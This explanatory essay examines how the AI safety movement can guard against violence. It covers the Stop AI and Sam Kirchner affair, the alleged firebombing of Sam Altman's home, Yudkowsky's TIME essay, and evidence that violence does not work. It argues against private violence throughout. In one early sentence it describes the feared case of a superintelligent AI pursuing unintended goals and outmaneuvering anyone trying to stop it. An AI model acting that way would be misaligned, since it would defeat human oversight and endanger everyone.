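# How the AI safety movement can guard against radicalization and violence

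## The two cases behind the debate

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups and activists who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, with no common leadership or formal membership. Many people in it believe that AI could kill everyone, and some of them campaign to slow its development or ban it. Since late 2025, people in the movement have argued with each other and with their critics about how to keep that belief from leading anyone to violence.

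Two events made the question urgent. In November 2025 Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, disavowed one of its founders and warned AI companies that he might be dangerous. He disappeared and has not given his side. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old Texan whom prosecutors accuse of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Texan pleaded not guilty. Most of the public record in both cases therefore consists of allegations.

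### The belief and the groups

The belief concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who fear it argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that a system with other goals could outmaneuver anyone who tried to stop it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, but the worry extends beyond protesters. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

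PauseAI, an international campaign group, began in the same year. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* explains that the group wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, an idea that came from a March 2023 open letter by the Future of Life Institute. Its protests have mostly been small gatherings outside AI companies' offices, and it permits only lawful ones. PauseAI US is a separate organization with the same aim.

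Stop AI began in 2024 as an offshoot of PauseAI. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that its founders met through PauseAI and thought that group's methods too polite for the danger they saw. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI to prevent extinction, mass job loss and other harms. It describes itself as a "non-violent civil resistance organization", which in practice has meant civil disobedience: open, deliberate, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept arrest.

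The most important founders here are Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. Reichstadter was an experienced protester who, according to Fortune (2026), climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's decision on Roe v. Wade. Kirchner had moved to San Francisco from Seattle, and police arrested him in February 2025 for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office. He had often publicly committed himself to nonviolence, and friends told The Atlantic they had believed him. They also described him as hotheaded at times and under strain from his conviction that superintelligence was close and would almost certainly end human life.

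### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

On October 28, 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined earlier that year. Hall and several others disliked the bleak messaging that Kirchner favored. Hall later said he thought the disagreement had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". Most of what is known about what happened next comes from interviews that Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, a core organizer, gave to The Atlantic, which published its account in early December.

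They say the break came on Sunday, November 16, at a planning meeting for a demonstration. Kirchner objected to the wording of some of the group's messaging, the meeting fell apart, and he left saying he would carry out his own idea alone. That evening, Hall says, Kirchner confronted him and demanded access to Stop AI's funds. Hall refused because Kirchner's demeanor made him worry about how Kirchner might spend the money. Kirchner then allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. Hall showed The Atlantic his discharge form, which supports his account of an injury but does not show how the fight began. The magazine could not reach Kirchner for comment.

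Hall says that on Monday morning Kirchner apologized but seemed torn, complaining that the movement was going too slowly and that nonviolence was not working. Hall believes Kirchner's exact words were "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Later discussion of the case has relied heavily on this sentence, which comes only from Hall's memory of a private conversation the morning after the alleged assault on him. Even if Hall remembered it perfectly, the sentence describes a loss of faith in nonviolence rather than a plan.

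Members of Stop AI then called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do. According to Hall and Kaufmyn, nothing came of the call. The group expelled Kirchner over the alleged assault and handled the matter privately for a few days because they thought it was manageable.

That changed when Kirchner failed to appear at a court hearing over his February arrest. Members went to his apartment and found it unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle and left his laptop and phone behind. They contacted the police again and told several AI companies that they did not know where he was and that he could be dangerous.

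Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Wired reported that the company had told employees it had information that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees." Around the same time, police responded to a 911 call about a man making threats near one of the offices. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine whose coverage was critical of the movement, noted it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner.

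Stop AI went public the next day, according to City Journal. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a hostile commentary, reproduces the group's statement. The organizers wrote that they were concerned Kirchner "may be a danger to himself or others" and that they did not know his whereabouts or intentions. They said they had notified security at the major American companies developing superintelligence, but were "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued."

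The police account was more alarming. In early December the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that Techdirt quotes, reported that officers were still searching for Kirchner and warning that he could be armed and dangerous. The Standard also reported that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices, and its headline included the phrase "death threats".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The police warning repeated what callers had reported, while Stop AI's organizers spoke only of what they knew themselves. Someone outside the group may have heard a threat that the organizers had not. A caller may also have reported a fear as a threat, and published coverage shows how easily that happens. Transformer wrote that Stop AI had named Kirchner as having made threats, although the organizers had said they knew of no specific threat. City Journal wrote that Hall had refused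 to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's money, but Hall told The Atlantic that Kirchner had demanded money and that Hall had worried about what it was for.

No attack on an AI company followed. In the weeks after Kirchner vanished, friends said they were looking for him every day, and two people who knew him suspected he was camping somewhere. Remmelt Ellen, another Stop AI activist, wrote publicly, "I hope he's alive." In the most recent account, from mid-April 2026, Fortune reported that he was still missing, almost five months after he disappeared.

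### The attack on Sam Altman's home

By then the movement had a second case to answer for, in which somebody had thrown a firebomb. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI special agent Villalobos (2026) gives the federal government's version in an affidavit sworn on April 13, 2026. Such an affidavit only has to persuade a judge that there is probable cause for an arrest warrant, and Villalobos states that it leaves out facts not needed for that purpose.

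According to the affidavit, Daniel Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to San Francisco and, before dawn on April 10, threw a lit incendiary device at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody reported an injury. About 90 minutes later, Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices in his possession. Villalobos writes that surveillance footage from both places shows the same man.

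Officers also found a three-part document, which Villalobos says Moreno-Gama apparently wrote. A similar version was emailed that day to people at his former college in Texas. The first part, titled "Your Last Warning", carried his name. In it he said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example because he was going to urge others to commit such crimes. He also listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction" from AI. The third was a letter to Altman, in case he survived.

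The case bears on the AI safety movement only because of this document. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he gave the risk of extinction as his reason. The document would then be strong evidence of how he explained himself on the day, but much weaker evidence of what led him to that point.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to damage or destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. The firearm charge refers to an incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm for registration purposes. Neither federal charge is for attempted murder, although federal prosecutors say he came to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to Courthouse News's report on his federal court appearance. The judge at that appearance remanded him to the custody of the U.S. Marshals.

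The attempted murder charge is part of the state case, in which San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins also charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson, possession of a destructive device and other counts. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026) quotes her calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, answered the next day that the case was "a property crime at best" and that prosecutors had overcharged it. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) also reports that the state judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public. The two sides disagree about what he intended, which matters because attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill. The document and the reported remarks at OpenAI's doors will be very important to that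 question, as will his state of mind.

On May 5, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). Police were also investigating whether he had had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes their effort to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy and may have an innocent explanation.

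The latest reported step in court was a state hearing on July 8, 2026. After Moreno-Gama asked for more time, a judge set August 19 for the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) also reports that the court heard he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking diversion at that stage. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. No court had ruled on that claim by the time of the hearing.

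### How the movement responded

Other groups distanced themselves from Kirchner within days. PauseAI disavowed him by name. PauseAI US stressed its commitment to nonviolence and said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". The Transformer guide that carried this statement also reported that PauseAI had organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Both can be true if the protest came before Stop AI existed, or if PauseAI rather than PauseAI US ran it. Still, the overlap shows how small this community is. Even if a group cuts its formal ties with another, its members may already have protested alongside someone who later makes the news.

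Stop AI's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner disappeared, according to Fortune. Only weeks earlier, the group had made national headlines when a member of its legal defense team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater. Its other prominent founder, Reichstadter, was already gone. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025, while Stop AI says it removed him. He kept protesting, and held a hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic that September. In early December he was in San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

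Hall, now leading Stop AI without either man, told The Atlantic that he wanted a more hopeful message. The group would try to persuade people that things could turn out differently, and would rely less on frightening them, "even if the truth is scary." He also proposed a global general strike before AI takes so many jobs that workers lose their leverage. Hall had wanted the new tone before Kirchner left, so it was partly a continuation of the quarrel.

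Condemnations came even faster after the attack on Altman's home. In *You can't trust violence*, written as accusations spread on Twitter, one advocate described joining "a chorus" of others denouncing violence yet again. They called the attack the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that they knew of, and the Kirchner affair the first credible threat of one. They wrote that Kirchner's case was a surprise because Stop AI had had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start.

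Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack. PauseAI had more to explain, since Moreno-Gama had posted on its online forum. PauseAI (2026) called him "a lone individual", promised to keep its community spaces moderated, and invited journalists and investigators to get in touch. It also objected to people who used the attack to discredit peaceful advocacy. Despite their prompt condemnations, Fortune was profiling both organizations as groups facing questions five days after the attack.

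### Three questions

Much of the commentary treated the two cases as proof of a single claim about the movement. While much about the attack was still unknown, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Such an accusation combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

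Whether the belief that AI threatens human extinction justifies violence is a question of ethics and strategy, and the answer doesn't depend on what Kirchner or Moreno-Gama knew about AI. A person can think the danger is real and still have decisive reasons not to attack anyone.

Whether voicing the belief causes violence depends partly on facts about particular people, and those facts are hard to establish. Kirchner allegedly turned against nonviolence during a bitter dispute within his group. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about extinction and, by his lawyer's account, was psychotic at the time. The public record doesn't show what either man would have done had he never come across the warnings. Even proof that a warning had provoked someone would not show that the warning was false.

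Stop AI's organizers knew Kirchner personally. They saw him change over a few days, expelled him and called the police twice. PauseAI faced a stranger who had posted on its forum and lived in another state. A safeguard that depends on friends noticing a change would have had little chance of working in his case.

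## Whether a belief in extinction justifies violence

Many critics of the AI safety movement think that its members' beliefs commit them to violence, whether or not they admit it. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. AI development will probably kill everyone.
2. It is permissible to kill in order to prevent a far greater number of deaths.
3. Violence against AI developers would prevent the catastrophe or delay it.
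4. Therefore, violence against AI developers is permissible.

Hardly anyone who makes this argument accepts its conclusion. Critics use it to argue that people who hold the first premise are either dangerous or insincere. Campbell argued along these lines in *The Rational Conclusion* (April 2026), as did many accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restrictions on it. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples from X in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One poster asked an activist why she didn't bomb a data center if stopping AI was so important. Another said that people who feared extinction but refused to use violence were cowards. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear, described this as a trap, because critics can call believers a menace if they support violence and ignore them if they oppose it.

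If the conclusion is unacceptable, at least one premise must be false, but it doesn't have to be the first. The second and third are much easier to dispute, and neither depends on how AI works.

Critics with no sympathy for accelerationism have given a similar warning. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they regard as linked and dangerous, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists hold that the most important effects of our actions are those on the very distant future. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres traced the danger to a calculation by the longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. They calculated that if 100 trillion people are still to be born, lowering the near-term risk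 of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Torres feared that such calculations could excuse atrocities, and that believers might use "extraordinary means to stop anyone who stands in" their way.

In 2021, Torres gave examples of critics who said longtermists had intimidated or silenced them. Torres later raised the prospect of physical violence in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, writing that some believers had "flirted with the idea of targeted assassinations" of AI researchers and that one of these believers might seriously harm somebody.

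Torres is right that huge numbers can make almost any sacrifice look small. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on future generations, since more than eight billion people are alive now, and many people who fear AI are not longtermists. Huge numbers can also be used just as easily to argue against violence. If an attack made a ban on superintelligence slightly less likely, and so raised the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, the same calculation would count it as a million deaths. So even someone who reasons only by multiplying needs the third premise to be true before the stakes can justify violence.

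### The TIME essay

Accelerationists and TESCREAL critics both point to an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME on March 29, 2023. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was responding to the open letter that called for a six-month pause, which he thought asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of specialized chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training.

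The controversial passage concerned enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations" and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over "preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

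Coverage often misreported this. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching". Perkins, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that he was calling for "literal nuclear strikes". Neither claim is true. In a clarification two days after publication, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the risk that another country would retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

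He also objects to people quoting him as calling for "bombing datacenters". This distorts his position less, since an airstrike is a bombing. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* kept most of his meaning with its phrase about having to "bomb rogue data centres". Without the word "rogue", however, the phrase could describe one man with a truck bomb, because nothing in it indicates that governments would be acting against a treaty violation.

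One of Yudkowsky's own remarks is harder to defend. Someone on Twitter asked him how many people could be "allowed to die to prevent AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of "reaching the stars someday." He later deleted the tweet, worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. He had not endorsed one, but he had gone further than accepting a risk of war by naming a level of devastation he would accept to stop AGI. Vice's headline was therefore fairer to his views than its summary of the essay. The tweet also resembles what Torres had warned about, because in it Yudkowsky weighed the loss of billions of people against humanity's long-term prospects.

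Readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears were uneasy too. In the forum discussion of his essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, one commenter urged people to reject "naive utilitarianism", in which someone takes drastic action because a quick calculation favors it. Another replied that an international treaty might need a means of enforcement, but that this didn't give anyone permission to try other schemes that sounded as extreme. A third pointed out that bombing a country that had never signed a treaty could hardly count as enforcing it. Someone else cited as precedents Israel's strikes on an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and the essay was explicitly about countries that might.

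The accusation that Yudkowsky had licensed violence returned in 2026, when the AI engineer John Alioto argued that the airstrike line was violent rhetoric that had helped create the conditions for an attack on Altman's property. He was speaking on a show hosted by Liron Shapira, who defends Yudkowsky. Whatever its influence, the essay proposed action by governments and gave private citizens no role in enforcement. A reader could still wonder why someone who would risk nuclear war to stop AI would rule out a much smaller act of violence.

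### The case against private attacks

Yudkowsky answered that question in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted on April 13, 2026, three days after the attack. He began by distinguishing lawful force from private violence. Laws rest on force, he wrote, but in a well-run state that force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn. People who pay their taxes can expect not to be shot, but nobody can plan around an unknown number of strangers who have each decided whom to punish. He wants Altman to be subject to a ban on building superintelligence, like everyone else, and to fear no violence beyond the enforcement of that ban.

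He then disputed the third premise. A machine superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban protects nobody unless it applies everywhere. If Iceland alone allowed the relevant datacenters, the danger would remain. Progress also doesn't depend on any one person or company. Yudkowsky wrote that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close his company, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

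AI differs from many other causes, where partial success does some good. An activist who stops one coal plant, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But Yudkowsky argued that stopping 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5% of the people whom superintelligence would otherwise kill.

The delay would also be shorter than the percentage suggests. Suppose superintelligence is five years away. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, permanently losing 5% of them would delay it by about three months. But research doesn't speed up proportionally, because some steps have to wait for others. If doubling the workforce made progress only about 40% faster, the same loss would cause a delay of about seven weeks. One executive is far less than 5% of the field, and the company would soon fill the vacancy.

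Yudkowsky compared an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not help however certain the diagnosis or desperate the parent. One commenter objected that nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker might think that Altman is speeding up the race and that removing him would gain time. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into slowing down. The fact that executives can be replaced doesn't fully answer this, since their replacements could be frightened too. But the fear would have to slow companies all over the world, including those in countries where an attacker could never reach anyone, without making governments more protective of the industry.

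### Where the reply is open to challenge

The value of delay is a real difficulty for Yudkowsky, who can't consistently treat every delay as worthless. PauseAI exists to win time, and he wrote in 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But a moratorium would hold back all the leading companies at once, and governments could use the time to negotiate something permanent. An attack might delay one company by days or weeks while making that negotiation harder, and the time gained would have little value to the movement if the chance of a ban were lost. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, explained why in a post quoted by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Once people kill for a cause, he wrote, leaders who support it feel like "cowards caving to terrorists".

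Yudkowsky's distinction between state and private force also has limits. State force kills people just as private force does, and governments often use it unpredictably or unjustly. Yudkowsky concedes most of this. He says that lawful force can be terribly wrong and that unlawful force can occasionally be defensible, and gives the abolitionist John Brown as a possible example. But he claims that people are safer living with rules they know, even bad ones, than with attackers whose rules they can't know.

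An airstrike on a country outside the treaty doesn't fit this description well. Yudkowsky acknowledges that most treaties bind only their signatories and that such a strike would be extraordinary. With enough warning, the government building the datacenter could predict the strike and avoid it. The technicians inside might have less choice, and people killed in distant cities by nuclear retaliation would have had none. The distinction gives Yudkowsky a good answer to the charge that he supports private attacks, but it doesn't show that his treaty is worth the danger. MIRI's own governance researchers are wary of some kinds of state force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors an internationally agreed halt and judges that a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects by sabotage and deterrence carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

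A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that legitimate force doesn't always come from the state, and cited Parliament's war against Charles I. The commenter said people who have no lawful way to protect themselves can be expected to act in self-defense. But Parliament, unlike one man with a bottle of gasoline, was an institution with an army and a claim to represent the country. Self-defense also requires that force be necessary and have a reasonable prospect of stopping the threat. If the AI race would continue without one developer, killing him fails the second condition, even if every peaceful effort has already failed.

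In his 2023 notes to the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He thought law would probably fail, but he did not conclude from this that violence would work.

The X account Accelerate Harder complained that the movement's condemnations of violence rested mainly on a cost-benefit argument, which is different from simply not wanting violence. Mowshowitz replied that people talk about effectiveness because it is the less obvious point, and that nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral. Mowshowitz added that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective."

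This rejects the second premise, as most people would in other settings. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need, even though more people would live. Someone who believes that murder wrongs its victim, whatever good it does elsewhere, has a reason not to attack AI developers that doesn't depend on any forecast about the race. Some philosophers who accept such rules would allow exceptions to avert a catastrophe, but they would still need to know that the killing would avert it.

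In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that anyone could know a killing would do more good than harm. He argued that people evolved to seek power while sincerely believing they were seeking it for the good of the group. Someone who concludes that a murder would benefit everyone should therefore suspect their own reasoning. Someone posing a thought experiment can stipulate that killing one person will definitely save five, but a real would-be killer has only fallible human judgment that it will, and many people in history have felt just as sure and been wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that humans should follow a rule against such acts even when breaking it seems to do more good.

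This argument still rests on consequences, so it may not satisfy critics who want the movement to call murder wrong in itself. But it does counter the suggestion that Yudkowsky would favor violence once he found a plan that looked effective, because he had argued 15 years before the TIME essay that people should distrust such plans.

### Evidence on whether violence works

Yudkowsky also appealed to statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth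 and Stephan attributed much of the gap to participation. More people will join a campaign if they don't have to fight, they argued, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to win over officials and soldiers.

The campaigns being compared chose their own methods, so violence may not account for the whole difference. Some groups take up arms because a government has already crushed peaceful protest, and they might have lost either way. About a quarter of the violent campaigns won, so violence doesn't always fail. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post cited the American Revolution to make the same point. One also cited the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, some of whose members later held university posts. But their later careers don't show that the bombings advanced the group's political aims.

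None of these campaigns much resembles an attack by one person on a company executive. The violent campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan counted were organized armed struggles, each with at least 1,000 participants. A lone attacker has no army and can't hold territory or govern, so the 26% success rate is no guide to his chances. The campaigns also opposed governments, whereas the AI safety movement needs governments to pass and enforce a ban.

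Research on public opinion is more relevant to the movement's situation. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined studies of how a movement's tactics affect support from people outside it. In such experiments, participants typically read a short news-style account of a protest and then rate their support for the protesters. Nonviolence increased support by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which researchers usually call a small effect. Violence had no statistically significant effect (d = -0.04).

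The evidence that violence backfires is weaker than people in the movement often assume. Mowshowitz wrote that nothing hurts a cause more than violence, and David Krueger, an AI researcher, said that attacks "would backfire". But the pooled studies found, on average, neither a clear benefit nor a clear backlash. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another commenter warned that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence succeeds.

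Reading about a fictional protest is also a milder experience than learning that someone threw a firebomb at a real person's home. The real event may provoke more anger, and it can bring police investigations and new security measures that no questionnaire would record. It may also attract approval. Mowshowitz found Instagram users cheering the attack on Altman's home, apparently for reasons unrelated to extinction, but such approval is very different from support for an international treaty. The third premise holds only if an attack would stop or meaningfully slow AI development worldwide, and neither body of research gives any reason to expect that.

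## Whether warnings of extinction lead people to violence

A bad argument can still lead someone to act on it. A person who hears that AI companies are about to kill everyone might attack one, even if no attack by private citizens could prevent extinction. A true warning could also do harm, just as an accurate report of a bank's losses can start a run on the bank.

Wright (2026) argued in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that people are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, even if their words provoked it. He added that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he thought it fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, because conscientious speakers could use the answer to choose their words better.

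### The case against the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarmism, raised the worry before either case, asking on Twitter in December 2024 whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". After Kirchner disappeared, she argued in Techdirt that talk of "imminent doom" creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become radicalized. If the danger is great and close enough, every other consideration looks small. Kirchner had said on a podcast that activists didn't care about their criminal records, since a record wouldn't matter if everyone was about to die. The same reasoning could weaken other restraints.

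Weiss-Blatt also collected examples of activists describing AI developers as killers. Stop AI said it was trying to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if society treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Such language goes well beyond warning of a danger, because it names culprits and suggests what they deserve. But Reichstadter's words were a poor guide to his own conduct, since he went on to take part in blockades and a hunger strike.

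After the attack on Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt examined Moreno-Gama's posts on Discord, a chat platform. She concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". PauseAI said he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, according to Fortune (2026). None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Such posts can show what worried him, but not whether he became worried because of the forum or joined it because he was already worried.

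Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, made the charge more bluntly, writing on X that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". He also called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. American law treats speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that argues for an international treaty falls far short of that standard. Krishnan may have meant "incite" loosely, but "the logical outcome" confuses the claim that the book caused the attack with the claim that the attack follows logically from what the book says, and the first could be true without the second.

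OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that when people put such dark ideas into the world, "they do have consequences." The website Garry's List claimed that publications and politicians who took extinction seriously had "handed" Moreno-Gama his worldview. That may be how he came across the idea, but it doesn't explain why he allegedly acted on it when so many other readers of the same publications did not.

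Some investors had called the movement a cult or a danger long before the attack. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm once employed Krishnan (Revolving Door Project), wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that concern about AI risk had become a cult whose adherents were already calling for physical violence. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI. The Washington Post obtained recordings of private lectures in 2025 in which the investor Peter Thiel said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. But Thiel feared stagnation and world government, and Sacks was complaining about organized persuasion, so neither complaint is evidence that the warnings lead people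 to violence.

### The replies

The most common reply is that the heads of AI companies have said the same things. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes Altman writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up." Hours after the firebombing, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and said in the same post that fear about AI was justified.

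This makes it hard to blame campaigners alone, but it doesn't show that the warnings are harmless, since executives and campaigners could both have contributed. Their messages also differ. An executive who warns of extinction usually adds that his own company is working to prevent it, whereas Stop AI accused OpenAI of attempted murder. Lehane came to criticize the industry too, saying that AI companies had to improve how they talk about the technology (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*).

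Other critics of the industry think its talk of inevitability is at least as dangerous. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reported the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. People who expect to lose their jobs, or their children's future, and hear that nothing can stop it may give up on lawful politics. Wright added that powerful people were visibly closing off lawful routes, citing the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to a political committee that opposes AI regulation. He saw no reason to give this less weight than Yudkowsky's arguments in explaining the attack, but admitted he was speculating about the attacker's mind. His theory has the same weakness as Krishnan's, because millions of people have watched companies lobby against regulation without attacking anyone.

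Almost everyone who fears extinction from AI is peaceful, as defenders of the movement also point out. This shows that the fear is a very poor predictor of violence in any one person, but it doesn't rule out a small effect across a large audience. Suppose that ten million people take the warnings seriously, and that doing so raises each person's chance of attacking someone in a given year from one in ten million to two in ten million. The warnings would then cause about one extra attack a year, even though almost all of the ten million would never hurt anyone.

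Even if warnings of extinction lead some people to violence, it doesn't follow that others should stop giving them. Almost any serious warning, whether about war, climate change or a pandemic, could reach someone who is ready to commit violence. If governments and scientists had to avoid saying anything that might provoke the most unstable listener, they would have to keep quiet about the gravest dangers. But people can describe a danger without calling particular engineers murderers, and leaving out that accusation barely weakens the warning.

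Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks. But he also said people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort."

### The Zizians

Weiss-Blatt's article also mentions the Zizians, whom it calls a "murder cult". "Zizians" is the name outsiders gave to a loose group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been part of the Bay Area's rationalist community. Rationalists try to reason more accurately. Many were inspired by Yudkowsky's writing, and many worry about AI. LaSota shared that worry but fell out with the community's institutions, and in 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a rationalist event.

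Six deaths have links to the group:

- In November 2022, tenants allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California. Lind survived and shot one of them dead.
- At the end of that year, someone shot and killed a couple in Pennsylvania whose daughter was associated with the group.
- On January 17, 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack.
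- Three days later, a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and one of the two people in the car.

California prosecutors charged two people over the 2022 attack and a third with murdering Lind. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged the surviving occupant of the car in Vermont with Maland's murder and said they would seek the death penalty. The defendant pleaded not guilty. By the end of 2025 no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings. LaSota faced trespassing and weapons charges but no murder charge.

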